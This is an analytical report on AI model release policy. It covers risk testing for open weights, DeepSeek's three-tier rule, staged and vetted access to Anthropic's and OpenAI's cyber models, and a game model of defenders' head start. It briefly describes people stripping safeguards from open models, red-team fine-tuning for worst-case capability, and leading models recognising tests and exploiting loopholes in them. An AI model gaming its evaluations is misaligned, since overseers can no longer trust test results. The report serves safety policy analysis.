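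Filtering also works poorly against harms that require no special knowledge, such as insulting someone or talking to a child about sex. O'Brien and colleagues suspect this is why it has not reliably made models less toxic or less willing to comply with harmful requests.

Filtering also does little to prevent accidents, and may cause some. Rathi and Radford's token-filtered models were about a tenth as likely as the unfiltered model to answer common health questions correctly. The experiment was designed to produce this result, but a clinic would be worse off with such a model. A developer that removes dangerous chemistry should check that the model can still warn people which cleaning products not to mix.

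### Licences, updates and takedowns

The remaining tools depend on somebody's cooperation. A licence can forbid certain uses or require deployers to filter requests, and a company with a reputation and assets to protect has reason to obey it, but a fraudster does not. Licences are therefore more useful against accidents at established companies than against deliberate misuse.

Updates have a similar limitation. Concordia AI found the August version of V4 Pro substantially safer than the April version. A deployer may install the August version just to get a better model, and its deployment would become safer too. But a misuser who kept a copy of the April weights has a reason to prefer them.

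Takedown requests to hosting sites mainly hinder casual misusers, and they become less effective as copies spread. A month's delay could allow millions of downloads of a popular model. The developer would also have to pursue altered versions, because a request to remove the original does not automatically cover them. Casper and colleagues report that people have produced thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable safeguards. Takedowns are likely to work best in the first hours after a release, before many people have copied the files, but that is also when there is the least evidence of harm.

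### Where the premise holds

Premise 3 is false for closed models when the harm is visible in the request or the answer, as with working malware or instructions for a weapon. The developer's filter applies to every deployer, including the least careful. This minimum may have gaps, but the developer can fix them for everyone. The same is true of a cloud platform that has agreed to run the filters.

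Even with a closed model, the developer largely can't hold every deployer to a minimum when harm depends on the user's age, the product's purpose or the tools attached to it. In these cases, the developer can punish carelessness more easily than prevent it. Many of these harms are accidents, which mostly affect the careless deployer's own customers.

With open weights, the premise holds for almost all deliberate misuse, including fraud and most hacking. The main exception is specialised knowledge, such as parts of biology and chemistry, that the developer kept out of the training data. Even there, the minimum depends on how much money and time the misuser has. A well-resourced group might restore the knowledge or supply it in documents, but a casual misuser probably could not.

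A developer that releases open weights cannot enforce a minimum standard for preventing accidents, but it can influence the default behaviour most deployers start with. A careless company is likely to keep that behaviour because changing it takes effort. Better training before release can therefore make even a careless deployer's product safer, as long as the deployer doesn't want to undo the training.

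## Deciding whether to release when the least careful deployer is unknown

A developer has to decide whether to publish a model's weights before it knows who will run them. It cannot survey the deployers, because most of them have not downloaded the model yet, and the least careful may not do so until a year after release. Developers therefore test the model instead, but they disagree about what the tests should measure.

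### Worst-case and marginal-risk tests

In a *worst-case test*, the developer estimates how much harm the least careful or most hostile deployer could cause with the model. The developer does not need to know who that is, because it assumes the deployer takes no care at all. In a *marginal-risk test*, the developer counts only the harm that the release would add. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor et al., 2024) proposes judging open models by marginal risk.

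The worst-case and marginal tests can rank the same models in opposite orders. Suppose fraudsters could complete 1,000 frauds a month with model A, but could already complete 980 with existing open models. With model B they could complete 100 equally damaging frauds of another kind, compared with 10 using existing tools. Model A looks ten times worse in a worst-case test, but releasing it would add 20 frauds a month, while releasing model B would add 90. The worst-case figure is the amount of harm banks and police have to prepare for, and the marginal figure is the amount the developer would prevent by holding the model back.

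A developer can combine the tests by running the same worst-case test on the new model and on the best alternatives, then comparing the results. If testers strip the safeguards from the new model but test the alternatives as published, the release will seem to add more risk than it does.

Testers also have to decide whether to assume that the worst deployer is careless and will run the weights without filters, or is hostile and will alter them. Tse and colleagues point out that ordinary tests, in which a tester types requests and reads the answers, give only a lower bound on the worst case. They want developers to attack their own models before release, for instance by training them for harmful tasks.

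An estimate of accident risk should assume a deployer who means no harm but installs the model as published and adds nothing, or trains it further on harmless business data. Tse and colleagues cite research in which such training unintentionally weakened a model's safeguards. The marginal risk of accidents can also be negative. If a clinic would otherwise keep using an older model that makes twice as many dosing errors, the release reduces harm even if the clinic never checks the new model's output.

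### OpenAI's study of gpt-oss

OpenAI combined the two tests before releasing its open-weight model gpt-oss in August 2025. In OpenAI's *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs*, researchers made the model as capable as they could in biology and cybersecurity to find out what a hostile deployer might get from it. They compared this version with OpenAI's closed model o3 and with other open-weight models.

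The altered gpt-oss did worse than o3. OpenAI had rated o3 below "High" in both fields on its own scale of dangerous capability, so gpt-oss appeared to fall below that level too. Compared with other open models, gpt-oss might slightly increase what people could do in biology, but it did not substantially advance the frontier. These results contributed to OpenAI's decision to release the weights.

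The comparison with o3 checked the absolute level of danger, and the comparison with open models checked marginal risk. Both favoured release, so the study does not show what OpenAI would have done if they had conflicted. The result also depends on how much capability OpenAI's own staff could draw out of the model. Tse and colleagues later reasoned that an open model becomes dangerous at a lower level of capability than a closed one, so scoring below a closed model would not alone justify release.

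The findings describe the models of August 2025, so another developer can reuse OpenAI's method but not its conclusion. Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek* (2025) reports that by that December, Chinese open-weight models seemed to have caught up with those from elsewhere or even overtaken them. In 2026 Kimi K3 came close to the best American models. A new model no better than gpt-oss would add very little today, but one that leads the open models is likely to be far more capable than o3 was.

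### DeepSeek's three tiers

DeepSeek's policy of 3 December 2026 turns comparisons of this kind into a standing rule. The 12-page document covers four risks: cyberattacks, chemical and biological harm, harmful manipulation, and loss of control, meaning that people can no longer reliably steer, change or shut down a model. A day later, Guancha's *DeepSeek首次写明什么情况不开源* (2026) reported that the file had disappeared from DeepSeek's website, and relied on copies saved by social media users. The removal does not prove that DeepSeek has dropped the policy, and ChinaTechNews still described it as current on 5 December.

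As a first step, DeepSeek assesses the weights separately from the hosted service, without counting the filters that protect the service.

The evaluators then determine, in the order 程 sets out, what the model can do, whether it tends to do it, and whether the safeguards available in that channel reduce the risk to an acceptable level. A model's tendencies matter for accidents and loss of control, but much less for misuse of open weights, because a hostile deployer can train the model to behave differently.

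DeepSeek tests every candidate for open release with the service-level safeguards off. Like Concordia AI's unguarded tests, this covers a deployer that adds no safeguards, but not one that alters the weights, as OpenAI's staff did with gpt-oss.

The test results place the model in one of three tiers. DeepSeek sets the tier separately for each area of risk and does not use the model's overall ranking, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026).

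| Tier | Position in that area | Conditions for publishing the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model | The ordinary safety assessment |
| L2 | Level with or above the strongest open-weight model, but below the leading closed models | A red-line analysis, protective measures, consideration of a staged release, and committee approval |
| L3 | Level with or above the leading closed models | A red-line analysis that leaves a documented safety margin, and committee approval |

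DeepSeek uses a red-line analysis to compare the risk that remains after its protective measures with outcomes it considers unacceptable. Guancha traces these red lines to a separate framework by Concordia AI and the Shanghai AI Laboratory. At the L2 tier, DeepSeek must also favour protective measures that still work after release. It will not release a model at any tier if it judges the remaining risk unacceptable.

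DeepSeek uses its tiers, a marginal-risk test, to decide how closely to examine a model. For more capable models, it uses the red-line analysis, which is closer to a worst-case test, to decide whether they can be released. L1 models skip that analysis, on the assumption that people who want to do harm already have something better.

The committee has at least seven members, including a chair and two vice-chairs, from DeepSeek's management, security, legal, policy, model, product and operations teams. Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Releases AI Risk Management Policy* (2026) notes that DeepSeek may also invite outside experts. The people who run the safety tests must be organisationally separate from those who manage releases. But some committee members will work on products that benefit from a release, and 刘 doubts whether companies will keep such promises when safety conflicts with commercial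 interests.

Outsiders will have limited means of checking DeepSeek's release decisions. DeepSeek says the documentation it publishes for each model will list the risks evaluated and explain the decision to release. But ChinaTechNews reports that the policy relies on expert judgement instead of numerical limits. It also reports that DeepSeek has not committed to publishing its full analysis of an L3 model's safety margin, which is the main protection in the most dangerous cases.

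### A model that leads in one area

Suppose DeepSeek has a new model that is better at cyberattacks than any open model but weaker in biology. The scores below are invented and range from 0 to 100.

| Area | New model | Strongest open model | Leading closed model | Tier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | 66 | 60 | 75 | L2 |
| Chemical and biological harm | 45 | 50 | 70 | L1 |
| Harmful manipulation | 52 | 55 | 65 | L1 |
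| Loss of control | 40 | 48 | 60 | L1 |

The new model averages about 51 and the strongest open model about 53. An overall ranking would place the new model behind one that people can already download, so its lead in hacking would get no extra scrutiny.

DeepSeek cannot publish the model's biology knowledge while withholding its hacking ability. The L2 conditions for cyberattacks therefore control the release of all the weights. DeepSeek could still offer the model as a hosted service if it passed the assessment for that channel.

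Lasting protective measures are hard to find in this case, because filtering the training data works less well for hacking than for specialised biology. Approval would therefore depend mainly on the red-line analysis and on whether a staged release would give defenders time to repair their systems. If the six-point lead were in biology instead, the model would still be in L2, but DeepSeek would have a more durable measure available.

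A model's tier can change even if the model doesn't. If another company published an open model that scored 68 for cyberattacks, DeepSeek's model would drop to L1 and avoid the red-line analysis. This makes sense as a judgement of marginal risk, because holding back the weaker model would then protect hardly anyone. But the hacking skill available to the public would have risen from 60 to 68, and DeepSeek's model would be just as dangerous as before.

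Small differences in score also matter a lot under this rule. A model that scored 59 for cyberattacks would be in L1 and one that scored 60 would be in L2, though the gap could come from chance or the choice of questions. Evaluators who want to release a model could find reasons to put it below the cutoff.

### Two other approaches

Thinking Machines, an American AI company, published *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026) after releasing two open-weight models, Inkling and Inkling-Small. The company says a safe release depends both on the model and on whether the organisations around it are ready to defend themselves. It chooses the most open form of release that its evidence supports, then uses what it learns to decide on the next step.

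Neither Inkling model was among the most capable available, so the company mainly considered what each would add to existing open models. Its own tests covered weapons and hacking, general misuse, and harmful text, image and audio requests in 17 languages. Four outside organisations also tested Inkling. The company trained the models further to bring out their worst-case capabilities, as OpenAI had done with gpt-oss. It concluded that release was unlikely to add material risk.

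Thinking Machines did not rely only on low scores for dangerous capabilities, but also considered whether its models' ease of use, handling of images and sound, or ease of customisation could put existing capabilities within more people's reach. This matters because people blocked from misusing one model often lack the skill or hardware to switch to an open one. A small model that runs on an ordinary laptop might help people who could never have run the best open model, even if it scored lower in every area. Under DeepSeek's tiers, such a model would be in L1.

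Tse and colleagues' framework of November 2026 explicitly combines worst-case and marginal-risk analysis. They consider a release too risky if the model's capabilities, where people will run it, and who might misuse it together create more risk of harm than society can withstand. A model that is too dangerous one year could therefore become acceptable the next, once hospitals have repaired their networks. They recommend weighing the factors together but give no formula, so two reviewers could reach different answers.

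The result places a model in a green, yellow or red zone. The developer publishes the weights in the green zone, restricts access or releases the model in stages in the yellow zone, and suspends the release in the red zone. A model belongs in the green zone only if the risk from versions that others have altered is also broadly acceptable.

| | DeepSeek | Thinking Machines | Tse and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
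| Main comparison | The strongest open and closed models, area by area | Existing open-weight models | Existing tools and closed models |
| Worst deployer in the tests | One that adds no safeguards | One that trains the model for harm | One that alters the model in any available way |
| Readiness of defenders | A benefit to weigh against misuse | A separate question before each wider release | One of four factors in the threshold |
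| Loss of control | One of four risk areas | Part of the outside testing | Left out |

Tse and colleagues compare open weights with a hosted version of the same model, and they leave out loss of control because they see no substantial evidence that open release makes it worse. DeepSeek's tiers compare a new model with models that others have already released. A developer that reports a low marginal risk therefore needs to state its baseline. For example, publishing the weights could add little risk compared with hosting the model, even if the model should not be running at all.

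The similarities between DeepSeek's policy and the framework are weak evidence that either is right, because Concordia AI helped write both the framework and the red lines that DeepSeek uses. Concordia AI also evaluated DeepSeek's latest model for a fee.

### When small steps add up

Each release in a long series can pass a marginal-risk test even though nobody would have approved the whole series together. If each release adds 5 percent to the risk and becomes the baseline for the next, the risk rises by about 63 percent after ten releases (1.05¹⁰ ≈ 1.63) and more than doubles after 15.

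Small gains in ability can also produce a larger rise in risk. Suppose an attack has six stages and a model completes each stage half the time, so the whole attack works about 1.6 percent of the time. Each new model is 5 percent more likely than the last to complete each stage, which looks like a modest improvement to a developer comparing scores on single stages. After ten releases, the success rate is 81 percent for each stage and 29 percent for the whole attack.

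DeepSeek partly addresses this by requiring its evaluators to record both the marginal and the cumulative contribution of a release. Tse and colleagues want developers to periodically review whether earlier releases have changed the appropriate threshold. Red lines also help, because they do not move when another company publishes a better model. But under DeepSeek's policy, an L1 release does not go through a red-line analysis.

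A developer could also measure every release against the models that were available on a fixed date. With a limit of 10 percent above that baseline, the second 5 percent increase in risk would exceed the limit, since 1.05² is 1.1025. But if ten other companies had together already raised the risk by 63 percent, this rule would make an eleventh withhold a similar model even though doing so would prevent almost nothing. The fixed baseline is more useful to a regulator or a group of developers that can limit all the releases.

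### Benefits and defenders' gains

Critics of worst-case testing object that it measures only harm, when a model that helps one criminal may also help thousands of hospitals and researchers. This is a good reason not to base a release decision on the test alone, but it doesn't make the estimate of harm wrong, and a developer needs that estimate to weigh against the benefits.

A worst-case test also shows what could happen, but not how likely it is. A model might enable a terrible attack only for a group with expert staff and expensive equipment, and few such groups may want to carry one out. DeepSeek's evaluators have to record the likelihood and severity of each harm, along with their uncertainty.

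Defenders' gains are harder to account for, because defenders can reduce the harm itself. Thinking Machines cites Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that found thousands of unknown software flaws in April 2026. Defenders can use such a model to repair flaws before anyone exploits them, but attackers can use it to exploit many systems that have not yet been repaired. Tse and colleagues accept that open weights can help defenders, who can adapt the model and run it on their own machines, but they say the overall risk falls only if defences improve faster than attackers gain access to better models.

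The benefits of a release should also be measured against what is already available. If a developer argues that its model adds little risk because similar models are available, it should expect most of the benefits to be available already too. Defenders who can use a hosted model do not need the weights for every task. But open weights have some benefits that a hosted service cannot fully match. A hospital can keep patients' records on its own computers, researchers can study the model's internals, and no supplier can withdraw the model. A fair comparison would weigh these additional benefits against the additional misuse.

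### What tests before release can miss

A developer tests a model with the tools available at the time, but people will run the weights for years. Someone may later connect the model to better software for carrying out long tasks, find a cheaper way to train it, or combine it with another model. AI agents improved enough within about a year to change O'Brien's view of his own filtered models.

The tests may also understate what a model can do on the day of release. Tse and colleagues warn that leading models increasingly recognise tests and exploit loopholes in them. A developer's staff have limited time, and a well-funded attacker might spend more on altering the model than the developer spent on testing it.

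Tse and colleagues want developers to test a model again whenever they change its training, design, tools or form of release. The developer can act on the new results if the model is hosted, but can only warn people and help them prepare if the weights are already public. Tse and colleagues therefore treat risk estimates for open models as more uncertain than those for hosted ones.

The developer can also leave a safety margin, because a modest improvement in tools could push a model that barely passes today over the limit. DeepSeek requires a margin only in L3, where models match the leading closed ones. A model just below that level might need one almost as much, particularly in a field such as hacking, where the tools change quickly.

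### The value of waiting

A developer who might learn more by waiting has a reason to wait, even when the expected benefits of a release exceed its expected harm. Suppose publishing a model's weights would bring 100 units of benefit, but there is a 10 percent chance that the model is dangerous and would also cause 600 units of harm. The expected value of releasing it now is 100 − 0.1 × 600 = 40 units, so release looks better than never releasing.

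Now suppose the developer can wait three months for further tests, and the delay reduces the benefit by 10 units. If the tests show that the model is dangerous, the developer keeps the weights private.

| Decision | Expected value |
|---|---|
| Publish the weights now | 40 |
| Wait, but learn nothing | 30 |
| Wait and detect half of dangerous models | 55.5 |
| Wait and detect all dangerous models | 81 |

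Waiting is worthwhile in this example if the tests would detect at least about a fifth of dangerous models. The threshold is this low because the harm the tests might prevent is much larger than the loss from the delay. The calculation leaves out false alarms, which would make waiting less attractive.

The result depends on the developer being unable to recall open weights. A developer could release a hosted model now and switch it off if it proved dangerous. If that limited the net loss in the bad case to 30 units, releasing immediately would be worth 0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 30 = 87 units, which is more than waiting three months for even a perfect test. The same uncertainty can therefore justify offering a hosted model immediately while delaying the release of its weights.

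This reasoning does not justify waiting forever, even though there is always more to learn, because every delay has drawbacks and further tests eventually reveal less. After the first three months, the developer should wait again only if it expects another round to find enough dangerous models to justify the delay. Thinking Machines argues that a model it holds back today may become safe to open as defences improve, but that the steps must come quickly enough for defenders' lessons to remain relevant.

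Waiting may also be less valuable if another company is about to publish an equally capable model. The developer can reduce the downsides of a delay by offering a hosted version in the meantime, which gives users some of the model's benefits and gives the developer evidence of how people use it.

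## Staged access and the vetting of deployers

A developer that offers a hosted model can also choose who may use it. Under *staged access*, it releases the model to vetted or limited groups first and to wider groups later, which can keep the least careful deployers out for a while.

Staging can also give defenders time to repair their systems before attackers get the same model, and it can reveal problems while the developer can still withdraw access. These aims partly conflict, because a first group of careful companies will do little harm but will also teach the developer little about how a careless company would use the model. For example, a toymaker with good filters would not have discovered what Kumma could say without them.

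Small groups are safer even if the developer cannot tell which applicants are careless. Suppose one applicant in 100 is careless and the developer picks at random. A group of 20 has an 82 percent chance of containing no careless deployer, but a group of 200 has only a 13 percent chance. Vetting therefore has to become more accurate as the group grows to keep the chance of admitting a careless deployer from rising.

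All this works best with API access, because a single leak of the weights would end the staging for good.

### Who, what and how much

A developer can limit who has access, which capabilities they can use, or how much they use the model.

A developer can give everyone access to a model while restricting its dangerous capabilities. According to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, the company's Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 are the same underlying model. Anyone can buy Fable, which has safeguards that block or limit risky work in cybersecurity and biology, but only vetted organisations can use Mythos.

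A narrower form of access gives customers the model's results without letting them instruct it. In August 2026 Anthropic began running its Claude Security product on Mythos 5. The product scans a company's own code, lists the flaws it finds and suggests repairs, but the customer cannot ask for an *exploit*, working code that takes advantage of a flaw. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) argues that the riskiest behaviour occurs when users have direct access to a model. A careless customer can do less damage with a list of suggested repairs than with the model itself, although a thief could still use a list of unrepaired flaws.

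Limits on the number of requests reduce the harm that a careless deployer can do before anyone notices. In the earlier example, the careless deployer fulfilled 4,000 harmful requests when half the misusers went there. Capping it at a tenth as many requests would cut that to 400. The cap would help much less against an attacker who needs only one success, and misusers could get around it by opening several accounts. It works better against accidents, because a company with a faulty product has no reason to evade it.

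### PIRG's sign-up test

Most API models have no vetted first group of deployers, because almost anyone with a bank card can sign up. In March 2026 the PIRG Education Fund, the consumer group that had tested the Kumma bear, published *Not for Kids. Found in Toys.*, for which its researchers tried to sign up as developers with OpenAI, Google, Meta, xAI and Anthropic. Landymore reports that every company except Anthropic asked only for basic information, such as an email address and a credit card number. Anthropic asked how the applicants meant to use its models and whether their product was for minors.

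The researchers then built chatbots that imitated an AI teddy bear on three platforms, taking less than 15 minutes for each. *Many AI toys claim to use chatbots meant for adults and teens* identifies the platforms as Google's, Anthropic's and OpenAI's, so Anthropic's question did not stop PIRG from gaining access.

Such a question helps mainly with honest applicants, since a fraudster will lie. A toymaker that has given little thought to safety will probably admit that its users are children, and the developer can then impose stricter rules or ask to see the product. RJ Cross, who co-wrote the report, told Landymore that an AI company should at least want a list of everyone who said they were making a product for children.

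Written rules had not filled the gap. Google forbids developers to use its models in products for minors, yet PIRG found at least five toys on sale whose sellers claimed they used Google's Gemini. OpenAI allows toymakers to use its models, and had said earlier that toymakers were responsible for keeping minors safe. Gadget Review's *20+ “Kids” Toys Actually Run on Adult-Grade ChatGPT* reports more than 20 toys using OpenAI's models. Sellers can be wrong about their suppliers, though, as FoloToy may have been.

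The test shows how easily a new customer can start using a model, but a developer can also exercise control after that. PIRG built simulations and did not sell toys, so it could not find out whether the developers would have noticed a real product with thousands of young users. OpenAI told PIRG that it runs classifiers to help protect minors and acts against customers that break its rules. A developer might also examine customers more closely as their use grows, which a 15-minute trial on a new account would not reveal.

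### Anthropic's Mythos models

Developers have vetted customers much more thoroughly for hacking tools than for toys. In April 2026 Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview only to a group of organisations it called Project Glasswing. Anthropic's *Claude Project Glasswing* names 11 outside launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and mentions over 40 more organisations that build or maintain critical software.

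On 2 June Anthropic announced about 150 more members of Project Glasswing, in more than 15 countries. It chose organisations whose software could cause a catastrophe if attackers broke into it. For most of them, it estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people (Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026)). New members also had to meet its security requirements. A large water company could be important enough to qualify and still have poor security, so the developer needs both tests.

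Anthropic wrote in the same announcement that a general release would need safeguards that stopped misuse without blocking legitimate work, and that neither it nor, as far as it knew, any other developer had built them yet. A week later it launched Fable 5 for the public with strict but imprecise safeguards. Fable 5 passed some high-risk requests about cybersecurity and biology to the older Claude Opus 4.8, and Anthropic told Axios that this would also affect some legitimate security work (Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026)). These safeguards were enough for Anthropic to release the rest of the model while keeping its hacking skills for vetted users.

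In October Anthropic opened Mythos to applicants through a programme with published criteria. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* describes three tiers.

| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main uses | Analysing malware, checking and ranking flaws | Authorised break-in tests, writing exploits | Authorised attacks on systems such as power grids |
| Applicants | Organisations and individuals | Organisations | Organisations |
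| Evidence | Identity and a description of the work | Also proof of skill, such as certified testers or an accreditation | Also authority to test critical systems, and a list of work that Red Team Access blocks |
| Users per organisation | No default limit | 75 | 25 |
| Target for a decision | Two days | Two weeks | None; the US government helps with the review |

Approval covers only an organisation's own security work. A security firm that wants to use the model for clients needs separate approval for each service. Anthropic accepts services in which the firm's staff run the model and hand over finished results. It has also begun to accept some defensive products, but not yet those that let customers instruct the model or see its raw output.

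This rule is relevant to premise 2. A blocked misuser can move to a careless deployer only if that deployer serves outsiders, and most members of this programme are not allowed to do so.

### OpenAI's vetted access and the GPT-5.6 preview

OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber programme admits more people. In April 2026 the company was expanding it to thousands of individual defenders and hundreds of teams, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI expands its cyber defense program with GPT-5.4-Cyber for vetted researchers*.

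By May, OpenAI had three levels of access. Its *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) illustrates them with a request to write an exploit for a published flaw. Ordinary GPT-5.5 refused. With trusted access, the same model wrote the exploit but refused to try it on a live target. GPT-5.5-Cyber, a version for a smaller group that defends critical infrastructure, built the tools for the live attack and tried them on a test server. OpenAI had trained this version mainly to refuse less, so it was more dangerous because of what it was allowed to do more than because of any added skill.

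From June, individuals using the most permissive models had to protect their accounts with stronger login security. OpenAI expects to widen access as it gets better at verifying customers, restricting them to approved uses, and detecting misuse. It named no date or measurable threshold.

The US government helped choose which companies got early access to GPT-5.6. Two White House offices, one for cybersecurity and one for science policy, asked OpenAI to stagger the release, according to Quartz (2026). A preview began on 26 June with about 20 companies. The Information quotes a memo in which Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told staff that the government would be "approving access customer by customer". *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), OpenAI's public account, describes the arrangement more mildly, calling the companies trusted partners whose participation OpenAI had shared with the government.

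OpenAI had expected to stagger the release, but not to need approval for each customer (Axios, *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions*, 2026). It said such a process should not become the norm, because it kept the best tools from many people who needed them, including defenders. OpenAI described its cooperation as voluntary (Fortune, 2026), but it may have felt that it had little choice. The government had just restricted Anthropic's newest models by order, and did not lift the restrictions on Fable 5 until 30 June (Center for AI Safety, *AISN #76*).

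According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), wider access came after more testing by the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation and meetings with officials. Its report that the government had approved the release relied on an unnamed source, and Reuters could not immediately verify it (*OpenAI gets US approval for broad GPT-5.6 rollout, Axios reports*, 2026). OpenAI made the model generally available on 9 July (Notebookcheck's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 is here*, 2026), 13 days after the preview began.

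OpenAI wanted the preview to show whether its safeguards stopped misuse and whether they interfered with normal work. Thirteen days may be enough to find the most obvious problems, but defenders need much longer to find flaws, write fixes and get users to install them.

### How long a head start defenders need

*The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) models this decision as a game between an AI lab, a defender and an attacker. The lab moves first. It can release a new model to everyone at once, give it to the defender some weeks before the attacker, or withhold it from both. The defender and the attacker then compete for 48 one-week rounds.

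The defender has to find a flaw, write a patch, test it and ship it, and users then take about nine weeks to install it everywhere. The attacker only has to find the flaw and build an exploit, or can work backwards from the patch once it ships. Each player attempts one step a week. Shipping a tested patch always succeeds, but the chance of success at every other step depends on which model the player has. An attacker with an exploit can use it every week, and the damage falls as more users install the patch.

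If a step has a chance *κ* of succeeding each week, it takes 1/*κ* weeks on average. Landolt and colleagues estimate that an attacker using Mythos Preview has a 31 percent chance of finding a flaw in a given week and a 26 percent chance of turning it into an exploit. The attacker therefore needs about 1/0.31 + 1/0.26 = 7.1 weeks. The same sum for each player, using their estimates for Mythos Preview and its predecessor Claude Opus 4.6, gives these averages for a single flaw:

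| Who has Mythos Preview | Defender ships a patch after | Attacker has an exploit after |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 10.2 weeks | 7.1 weeks |
| Only the defender | 10.2 weeks | 11.7 weeks |
| Neither | 13.2 weeks | 11.7 weeks |

(The times leave out attackers who work backwards from a patch. The middle row assumes that the attacker does not get the new model before finishing.)

The defender is ahead only in the middle row. A better model speeds up both players, but the attacker has fewer steps to complete, and users do not install patches any faster. In the full game, moving both players from GPT-4o to Mythos Preview raised attack frequency from 0.27 to 0.34 and hardly changed the defender's overall result. Withholding the model from both players also does not help, because the defender needs an advantage over the attacker.

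The lab chooses the number of weeks, *W*, that gives the highest value of

*U* = *u* − *c* · *W*

where *u* is the defender's welfare, which falls with the damage and with the defender's own expenses, and *c* is the cost of each week's delay. For Mythos Preview and two flaws, the best delay was 24 weeks. It improved the defender's welfare by 3.48 units compared with an immediate public release, where one unit is a week of damage from an exploit that nobody has patched against. At the assumed cost of 0.05 units a week, the delay cost 1.2 units. With only one flaw to repair, the best delay was about 12 weeks.

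The direction of this result is more reliable than the number of weeks, because it follows from the attacker's shorter path and would hold for many different estimates. The estimates came from five experts simulated by GPT-5.1, including a malware specialist and a compliance officer. They read each model's test results and guessed its weekly chances of success.

Landolt and colleagues varied these guesses 150 times for each of four new models, and an early release to the defender was best in 80 to 95 percent of cases. However, they varied the guesses only by as much as the simulated experts disagreed, and five versions of one model may share a mistake that the test would not reveal. There was no public data on the cost of delay either, so they chose a value from the range in which the lab's decision was not trivial. They concede that their model cannot give a precise duration.

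The game also includes only one lab. OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6 Sol was competitive with Mythos Preview on a test of exploiting software flaws, and released it to the public about 13 weeks after Project Glasswing began. By that measure, a 24-week delay would have lasted longer than Anthropic's lead, although GPT-5.6 had its own safeguards against hacking.

Real defenders also differ in how much early access helps them. Mozilla used Mythos Preview to find and repair 271 flaws in its Firefox browser before any public release of the model, which helped Firefox users who had never heard of Glasswing. A small hospital that maintains its own software would get no such help unless somebody with access examined its code.

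### Two ways for vetting to go wrong

A developer vetting deployers can err by admitting a careless one or excluding a careful one, and stricter vetting usually makes the first error rarer and the second more common. Suppose 1,000 deployers apply and 50 are careless. A lenient review admits 5 careless applicants and excludes 95 careful ones. A strict review admits 1 careless applicant and excludes 380 careful ones.

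| | Lenient review | Strict review |
|---|---|---|
| Careless deployers admitted | 5 | 1 |
| Careful deployers admitted | 855 | 570 |
| Careful deployers refused | 95 | 380 |

The strict review keeps out four more careless deployers, but also 285 more careful ones. That may be worthwhile for preventing accidents, because it removes four-fifths of the careless deployers and roughly four-fifths of the harm they would have caused. It does much less against misusers who can move freely between deployers, since they can all go to the one careless deployer that remains. A developer may therefore gain more by stopping admitted deployers from serving outsiders than by making the review stricter.

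Developers have more reason to notice the careless deployers they admit than the careful ones they exclude. A bad product can end up in the news, while a careful company that fails to get access usually just goes without the model.

One of the few documented cases of safeguards hindering careful users involves the security team at Hugging Face. While investigating the July 2026 break-in by OpenAI's agents, the team gave records of the attack to a leading commercial model. According to ThreatDown, a security vendor, the model's safeguards blocked the analysis because they could not distinguish the responders from an attacker. The team switched to an open-weight model on its own machines, which also kept sensitive data in-house.

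Here too, the commercial model's safeguards displaced a user, but this one was careful. In this case they prevented no harm and delayed the defenders during an emergency. The team could switch models only because another developer had published its model's weights, a benefit of open release that a count of misuse would not include.

Attackers do not need anyone's approval to get an open model. ThreatDown counted more than 6,000 models on Hugging Face that their publishers advertised as free of safeguards, with 22 million downloads in 30 days. Downloads are a poor measure of the number of users, many of whom may have had harmless purposes, but the figure suggests that criminals depend little on getting approval.

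The Hugging Face team could have avoided its problem if it had been vetted and approved beforehand. AppSec Santa (2026), a software-security site, describes how Anthropic's ordinary filter blocked the site author's work on a computer worm, but the same work went through after Anthropic had reviewed the author's application. A fast filter can apply strict limits to every user if a slower review then makes exceptions for people who can show who they are. Even Anthropic's two-day target for the lowest tier is too slow for a company already under attack, so defenders who expect to need access have to apply before an emergency.

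### Does vetting favour large firms?

Axios reported that organisations spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access to Mythos Preview, and described Anthropic and OpenAI as the new "kingmakers" of cybersecurity. A security firm with access may find flaws that its rivals cannot. The developers also profit, because they can sell a powerful model to selected customers before it is safe to sell to everyone. The criterion for joining Glasswing also favoured large companies, since few small ones run software that 100 million people depend on.

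Developers can reply that when large suppliers repair widely used software, its users benefit. Developers have also opened access to smaller applicants. Individual researchers can apply for Anthropic's Defense Access, and a small testing firm can qualify for Red Team Access without formal accreditation. The firm needs a registration at least a year old, public information about its services, two certified testers, and evidence of recent work. Anthropic has also promised $35 million in credits to organisations that help secure open-source software, much of which volunteers maintain.

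These measures address only part of the objection. An independent researcher cannot get Red Team Access, however skilled, and a firm founded six months ago has to obtain one of the formal credentials instead. Background checks and company-controlled devices cost a firm of three people proportionally more than a bank. Anthropic may also refuse an organisation because of the country it operates in or because it mainly serves military or police customers, though neither factor shows how careful the organisation is.

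Vetting also reduces applicants' privacy. They may have to submit an identity document and a selfie, which Anthropic says an outside company, Persona, stores on its behalf. Some careful researchers will prefer not to apply for this reason.

Published criteria at least let a small firm see which requirements it doesn't meet, and Anthropic allows refused applicants to reapply after seven days. But Anthropic still makes most decisions alone and can withdraw access at its discretion. If a few developers control tools that every security firm needs, there is a good case for letting an independent body hear appeals.

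### Stolen and resold accounts

Vetting establishes who applied for an account, but someone else may use it. ThreatDown reports that criminal marketplaces resell access to leading commercial models. A vetted account is a more attractive target than an ordinary one because its model refuses fewer requests.

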